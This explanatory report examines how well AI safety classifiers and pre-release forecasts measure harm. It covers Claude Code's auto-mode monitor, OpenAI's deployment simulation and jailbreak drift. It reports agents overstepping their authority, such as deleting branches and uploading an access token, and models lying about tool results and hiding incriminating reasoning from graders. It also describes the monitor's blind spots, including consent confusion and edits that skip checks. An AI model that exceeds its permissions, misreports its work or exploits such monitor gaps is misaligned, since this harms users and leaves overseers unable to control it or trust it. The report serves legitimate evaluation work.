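Suppose reviewers searching the unflagged traffic find 40 missed cases in a month. Users report 15, and six cases are on both lists. The reviewers therefore found 6 of the 15 reported cases, or 40%. If they found 40% of all the misses, the total is

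40 × 15 / 6 = 100

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. A standard correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(41 × 16) / 7 − 1 ≈ 93

The two lists contain 49 different cases, so there are probably 44 to 51 more that nobody found. If the guard correctly flagged 900 harmful messages, as in the first section's example, its miss rate is 9% to 10%. Counting only the known misses would give 5%.

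The estimate is rough because it depends on just six shared cases. The usual 95% interval runs from the 49 known cases to about 137. Matching errors can also change the estimate. If users described two of the six cases so vaguely that nobody noticed the matches, the overlap would be four and the simple formula would give 150.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to find a reported case than an unreported one. In practice, both reviewers and users tend to notice obvious harm. Here is a situation with the same three counts but 300 real misses:

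| Kind of miss | Real total | Found by reviewers | Reported by users | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Subtle | 240 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 40 | 15 | 6 |

The method estimates 100 misses when there are actually 300. Running it separately on the obvious misses gives the correct total of 60. But the subtle misses have no overlap, so the simple formula divides by zero, and the corrected version estimates 43 instead of 240.

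Routine work practices can also make the lists dependent. If reviewers investigate every user report before counting their own findings, their list grows to 49 and includes all 15 reported cases. The formula then gives 49 × 15 / 15 = 49, as if no cases had been missed. If they skip cases that users have already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The two groups should work separately and compare lists only at the end.

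A third list, perhaps from an automated scan, lets statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the other two. It can't account for harm that no list could include, such as advice that the user never realised was bad. Since most lists favour obvious cases, an operator should generally treat the estimated total as a minimum.

### An expert ranking against public incidents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the OWASP experts' ranking with public incident records. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, so they had good reason to hope that the ranking and the records would agree.

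Researchers collected 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies. Three language models sorted 6,639 of these into 20 risk categories, and one reviewer checked 1,200 by hand. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into what a model reads, to 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that models use to search documents.

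Estimating the real number of incidents in a category takes recall as well as precision:

real count = labelled count × precision / recall

In the category with 13% precision, 100 labelled records would imply 26 incidents if the models found half of the real cases, and 130 if they found a tenth. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate recall for this category, so they placed it by the expert vote alone when they combined the two rankings. Low precision on its own makes the corrected count smaller, and only low recall makes it larger, although they write that low precision calls for an upward correction.

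The experts' ranking barely agreed with the ranking from incident records. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident records, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second in the records.

Neither ranking is obviously right. Lambros and Wilson suggest that few prompt injections reach the public record because companies defend against them, in which case the risk could still be large. Misinformation ranks high largely because of news about deepfakes, and nobody had checked the models' precision on records from AIAAIC. More than a third of the labelled records (2,394) didn't concern a weakness in a language model, but problems such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition mistakes. An operator who wants test cases for a guard model would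 have to remove those records first.

The hand-checked labels are also questionable. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus on only 553 of the 1,200 records, or 46%. The reviewer must therefore have changed at least 350 or so labels to match the models' consensus. Some of those changes were probably corrections and others may have been anchoring, but with only one reviewer there is no way to tell which.

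Lambros and Wilson nonetheless call the expert ranking robust, because four "frontier" models failed to beat their original classification. That test is weaker than it sounds, because three of the four models (Llama 405B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3) had also labelled the corpus, and the answer key was the same reviewer's 1,200 labels. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. The published list gives incident data a weight of only a quarter, which seems about as much as this evidence can support.

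Incident records are least useful for new threats. Experts ranked poisoning an agent's long-term memory fourth and attacks through an agent's connected tools seventh. Both ranked sixteenth in the incident data, with almost no public cases. A developer who waited for incidents before writing tests for these attacks would have no tests ready when the first ones occurred.

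## What happens when one classifier is checked against all three?

In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a classifier to monitor its actions instead of having the user approve each risky step, as in manual mode. Anthropic and several outside groups have tested this classifier against attacks, human decisions and records of real use, and have reported miss rates from 5.7% to 81%.

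Anthropic's internal incident log, which includes the agent that deleted remote branches, also records one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to restructure a production database. All three agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this being overeager, and the classifier has to stop actions like these.

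Users' approvals are harder to learn from. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 article, and 97% according to its August article. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and we can't tell from the approval rate alone how many people click without reading. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but a plan gives them many more reasons to object than a command does.

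### How the classifier works

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read files, because reading can't change anything, and edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits later in version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to lean toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. In the March version, that input consisted of the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to allow an action it should block, and the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions.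 Without the results, however, the classifier has no record of what the agent found. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the name came from a list of jobs or the agent made it up.

### Three test sets

Anthropic published its first results on 25 March 2026.

| | 10,000 real actions | 52 real overeager actions | 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
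| Measure | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Miss rate |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that they were harmless. If it assumed they were, any dangerous action that the classifier rightly blocked would count as a false alarm, and the true false-alarm rate would be slightly below 0.4%. The rate could also be quite different for customers who do other kinds of work.

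The 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore combines operator labels with incident reports, and it contains only actions that somebody noticed. Nine misses out of 52 would be 17.3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so the figures may be averages over several runs. Anthropic used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so the miss rate on new overeager actions could easily be higher.

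For the third set, Anthropic generated attempts, many of them disguised, to send private data somewhere it shouldn't go, such as an untrusted code repository.

The classifier probably did better on the synthetic cases because they involve less confusion about consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In a real session, the user has nearly always asked for something related to the agent's overeager action, and the classifier can wrongly treat that request as permission. A synthetic attempt to send passwords to a stranger usually has no such request behind it.

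### What the second stage costs

The first stage flags 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the second clears 810 (95%) of those. The second stage also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged, so the miss rate rises from 6.6% to 17%.

If one in a thousand checked actions is dangerous, then for every million actions the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets through about 104 more dangerous actions. It is worth using if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which isn't obviously true. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked it and looks for another way, while a missed action could destroy a database.

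But false alarms also add up over a session, and few people would leave an agent running overnight if it was likely to stop after an hour. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, and about 5,000 with both stages.

### The classifier against human reviewers

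In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most Claude Code plans and published a second round of results. The main result came from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement between testers and the classifier, so the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

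| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the 13.6% may not apply to programmers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

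The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, an even lower share than they caught of the rest. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the overall share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got that far may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Comparing early and late rejection rates among testers with equally long sessions would help separate the two explanations.

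The classifier's 89% is also hard to apply elsewhere. The user's messages probably gave little reason to run the commands that the study inserted into sessions, which would make those commands easier to block than overeager actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used, and if there were only 20, they would amount to little more than 20 tests. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%, and the study reports no results on harmless commands that would show how often this one blocks them by mistake.

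Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

### Tests by outside red-teamers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, with recommendations, and held back a separate set. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo retested on the held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

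This is good evidence that the changes work on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The published fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is slightly weaker evidence because it pools the held-out attacks with the shared ones. If the miss rate on the held-out set also started at 12%, the new rate there would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

so pooling probably makes little difference. A bigger gap is that Anthropic reports neither the number of attacks nor the effect on false alarms. A classifier that blocks more of everything will also miss fewer attacks, and the 0.4% false-alarm rate belongs to the March version. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates. It does list what it means for a user to authorise an action as an open question for developers of such monitors, and this was the problem behind most of the misses in March.

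Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of prompt injection through web pages and other outside content. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way. The red-teamers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one.

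Even the 4% limit applies to the whole product, and the test shows very little about the classifier. With auto mode off and no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so a classifier that approved every action would have done almost as well. The same test was more informative about the equivalent feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no checks and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

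Later in August, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

### Sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10 where deleting rows from a production database is a 7. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level tested.

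Incident reports are valuable because they record actual harm, but nobody randomly assigned the users to auto or manual mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who follows that practice. He switches out of auto mode for his most sensitive work and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because a mistake there can do more damage.

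Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally dangerous modes look different. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 63 sessions per mode. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or whether people checked the model's grades.

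"Manual" sessions were also not always fully manual. By June, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which would still be a point in its favour, but it wouldn't show that the classifier makes better decisions than a person who reads the prompt.

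Counts of blocked actions are even weaker evidence. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May contained at least one block, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain a block even if every action were harmless. Somebody would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

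### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in every test described so far that has published error rates, and it released the August results a week before making auto mode the default. It disclosed many of the tests' limits, but Willison reasonably asked for more independent confirmation.

One independent test had already produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many were vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". Each simulated environment contained both the items the user meant and similar ones the agent wasn't supposed to touch. For each request, a language model compared the agent's actions with a fixed list of which items were which.

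| Actions | Number | Unauthorised | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 81% has a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%, which accounts for several actions coming from the same request. The figure depends heavily on the simulation, though. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited a local file that listed them, and the benchmark counted this as a deletion. On many real systems, editing such a list wouldn't delete anything. But some teams control their servers through files in the project folder, and for them the classifier's exemption for edits there is a real gap. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) indicates that these edits still skip the classifier.

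The 70.3% is a better measure of the classifier, and it doesn't seem to result from the automated judge's mistakes. A person checked 50 of the judge's labels and agreed with 44. At that error rate, about 30 of the 253 actions would be mislabelled. Even if all 30 were safe actions counted as misses, the overall miss rate would fall only from 81% to 76%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 17% comes from 52 selected actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a figure for production traffic. Neither number therefore estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

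Anthropic says auto mode should block an agent that guesses what a vague request means, and its examples include requests to clean up old branches and to cancel a job. In the stress test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch actions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job actions. A likely cause is the classifier's limited input, since it can't check who owns a job if it never receives the list of jobs. The classifier more often blocked commands that affected production systems, but this also stopped many legitimate restarts.

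Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with all permission checks off. With one run per task, the difference could be due to chance.

Outsiders can't easily investigate further because, as *Ajar* (2026) notes, Anthropic doesn't offer the classifier as a separate system. Researchers can test it only on actions that Claude Code's own agent proposes, so they get no verdict if the agent refuses to propose an action. In *Ajar*, the researchers got the agent to propose particular actions by putting instructions in its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. When they put the same instructions in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, apparently because it treated the message as permission. A test's result can therefore depend on where the tester puts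 the instructions.

### Why there is no single miss rate

The classifier seems good at recognising blatant danger and much worse at working out what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's own review of the classifier's misses and the stress test both support this, although they used different test sets. The overall miss rate therefore depends on what share of the dangerous actions in real use are ambiguous.

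Suppose the classifier misses 11% of blatantly dangerous actions, as in the tester study, and 70% of ambiguous ones, as in the stress test. These figures come from different versions of the classifier, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Ambiguous share of dangerous actions | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 41% |

Nobody has published the real mix. Anthropic could estimate the overall rate directly from a random sample of the actions that auto mode allowed, but the sample would have to be huge, as with guard models.

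Some users can decide whether to use auto mode without knowing the rate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those users even a classifier that misses 41% of dangerous actions is an improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every command before approving it. The tester study suggests that few people read that carefully, though engineers who look after production systems are probably more likely to.

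## Do estimates made before release hold afterwards?

Auto mode has no published miss rate in ordinary use to compare its test results with. A company can check an estimate made before release only by measuring the same thing in the same way afterwards. OpenAI has done this for several of the models behind ChatGPT, using a method it calls deployment simulation. The method estimates how often a new model will misbehave rather than how often a classifier will make mistakes, although an automated judge produces all the numbers.

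### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they randomly sampled user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They deleted everything after each sampled message and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer. An automated audit then searched the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.

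For each kind they tracked, they ran a grader (a judge with fixed instructions) on the new answers and used the share it flagged as the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran the same graders on its real answers to get the outcome. All the graders used GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the series.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 was the first of the four, so only the other three have forecasts. Of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonest or unhelpful behaviour, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

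### How close were the forecasts?

Here are some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

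The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will have one. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

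Williams and colleagues had preregistered the claim that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, publicly recording the claim and its test in advance. The result didn't support the claim (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average negative log-likelihood was slightly worse, and would still have been slightly worse without calculator hacking.

The paper emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the other 9 categories. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that the no-change forecast looks bad. The better argument for the simulation is that a no-change forecast can never warn of a change. A company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4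 would have wanted to know that lying about tools was about to triple, even if some of the simulation's other forecasts were poor.

Only OpenAI's first GPT-5.4 forecasts, filed on 6 March 2026, were strictly made before release. OpenAI then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or one based on difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

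To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The prompts then matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

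OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, explains that fixes to the simulation had changed the method too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened. A company that wants to test its forecasts has to keep running the old method until the outcomes are known, even if it already has a better one.

OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, with one of GPT-5.5. If the simulation understates both models' failure rates by half, the ratio between them is still right. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and 40% fewer bad answers on mental health than GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so we would expect one false positive for every ten categories in which nothing had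 changed. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, which suggests that the environment has become more realistic.

### Why difficult prompts predict ordinary rates badly

OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. On these prompts, 21% of GPT-5.4's answers counted as harassment, compared with 0.06% of its answers in real traffic. A company might hope that the two figures rise and fall together, even if it doesn't expect them to match.

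Williams and colleagues checked whether estimates of disallowed content made before release held afterwards. Over the three releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the prediction each time was no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation is probably better, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the extremism prompts, which had become too easy.

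In two other cases, both involving help with violent crime, the difficult prompts pointed the wrong way. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the unsafe share on difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. An invented example shows how both can happen at once:

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Old model unsafe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 1% | 10% | 20% |
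| Ordinary | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The new model fails twice as often as the old one on difficult prompts but gives half as many unsafe answers overall, because most of the old model's failures were on ordinary prompts. A test with only difficult prompts misses those failures.

Models can also recognise handmade tests, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from six groups of conventional tests. This probably doesn't explain the problem with the difficult prompts, since they came from real conversations.

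Testing for rare and severe harm still requires difficult prompts. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of simulation at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A tester who writes 500 prompts about nerve agents can learn how a model handles such requests even if none appear in the sampled traffic.

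Old conversations also can't include attacks that people invent after the release. Recorded attacks, like replayed incidents, only show how people responded to the old model. If GPT-5.2 refused an attacker's first message and the attacker gave up, the simulation can't show what the attacker would have asked GPT-5.4 next.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues ran it after the release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking beforehand. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They also concluded that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000, but this assumes that the audit finds everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one success is little evidence that it does.

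### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the company is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the result of each action. This second model can draw on the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past results.

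Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. Another model saw the real and simulated versions of a session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had all the extra information. A model that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

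That is a good result, but the original session is less useful to the simulator when the new agent does something the old one never tried. Those new behaviors are what a safety team most wants to know about.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

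### Can outsiders do this with public data?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see ChatGPT's traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each, and compared the flag rates in 19 categories with those in real traffic.

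Estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by roughly threefold or less on average. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat, which is surprisingly small for data that was two to three years old, and 1.8-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they cannot detect a 50% increase. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

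Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. A few very large errors probably account for much of that, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so a model had few chances to misreport a long task.

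Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without reading its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll could check their forecasts only because OpenAI has the real rates for its own models. An auditor who uses WildChat to forecast rates for another company's model can't check the forecast unless that company publishes the real rates.

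### Errors that agreement can't reveal

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it makes the same mistakes on both, they will agree even when both are wrong.

Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers per 100,000, and the grader catches half of them but also flags 20 harmless ones. The grader's measured rate is 25 both before and after release, so the two estimates agree, but both are 2.5 times the true rate. If a new model doubles the true rate to 20, the measured rate rises by only 20%, to 30, so this category wouldn't count among those that changed by at least 1.5 times.

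OpenAI has found mistakes of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored low on difficult prompts about hate because of requests to translate hateful text, and OpenAI's policy allows such requests. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts. Comparing forecasts with outcomes might not have revealed either problem.

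Only human labels can show whether the grader is right. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report error rates for the 20 categories. OpenAI does give figures for a separate monitor of its coding agents. Over ten runs on each transcript, the monitor caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases and 69% of borderline ones, but the first figure comes from only 21 human-labelled transcripts and the second from 63.

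False alarms are again the main worry because these behaviours are so rare. The graders flagged 3.7 unsafe answers about self-harm per 100,000, so two false alarms per 100,000 would make up more than half of the measured rate. At the measured rate, 700,000 answers contain about 26 flagged ones, and a clinician could check them in a day. Finding the harmful answers that the graders missed would take much more work, as with any other classifier.

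Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If a grader needs that information to recognise deception, a model that omits it more often will get a lower forecast and a lower measured rate after release, even if it deceives users just as often. This could explain some of the drop in flags on Astra's Codex tasks, though OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved.

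The ChatGPT study also left out a lot of traffic. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and everything sent through Codex or OpenAI's API. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat. Suppose a quarter of all traffic is excluded, and harmful answers occur 10 times per 100,000 in the included traffic and 50 times per 100,000 in the rest. The overall rate is then 20 per 100,000, but the forecast and the measured outcome would both be 10 because they leave out the same conversations.

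## How is calibration kept up as traffic, attacks and policies change?

OpenAI's forecasts covered the months around a release, but a classifier may run for years. Drift is any later change that makes its calibration wrong. The five main kinds affect different figures.

| What changes | Figures that become unreliable |
|---|---|
| The mix of harmless traffic | False-alarm rate and precision |
| The prevalence of harm | Precision, and the probability of harm at each score |
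| The attacks | Miss rate |
| The model that the classifier watches, or the one it is built on | Possibly all of them |
| The policy that defines harm | All of them, because the old labels no longer apply |

Suppose the first section's example classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, screens a million messages a day. If the share of harmful messages doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, it will flag 1,800 harmful messages and 9,980 harmless ones a day. Its precision rises from 8% to 15%, but its recall stays at 90%.

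The total number of flags rises from 10,890 to 11,780. A change in harmless traffic that pushed the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.09% would produce the same total, but precision would fall slightly, to 7.6%. An operator can usually tell the two cases apart by reading 300 flags, of which about 46 would be harmful in the first case and 23 in the second.

Changes in harmless traffic can be much larger than that. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to as much as 27.2% when thresholds set on curated prompts were used on real users' prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better, though still imperfectly, to another such collection.

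### JailbreaksOverTime

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of changing attacks. It uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, all dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from online forums. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks, and their dates are partly simulated. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these, favouring those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest.

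One detector was trained on the first month of labelled data and then frozen. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also tested weekly retraining. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data for the next detector, treating the labels as correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks overall, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better, also missing 0.3%.

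That result depended on a good start and on retraining the whole model with all the new data. These are the miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Setup | Frozen | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
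| One month of initial labels, only the most uncertain half of new data | 2.0% | 2.2% | not reported |
| One month of initial labels, only a final layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In the last four rows, self-training did slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Those rows come from single runs, so the small differences may be noise, but self-training clearly didn't improve the detector as much as human labels did.

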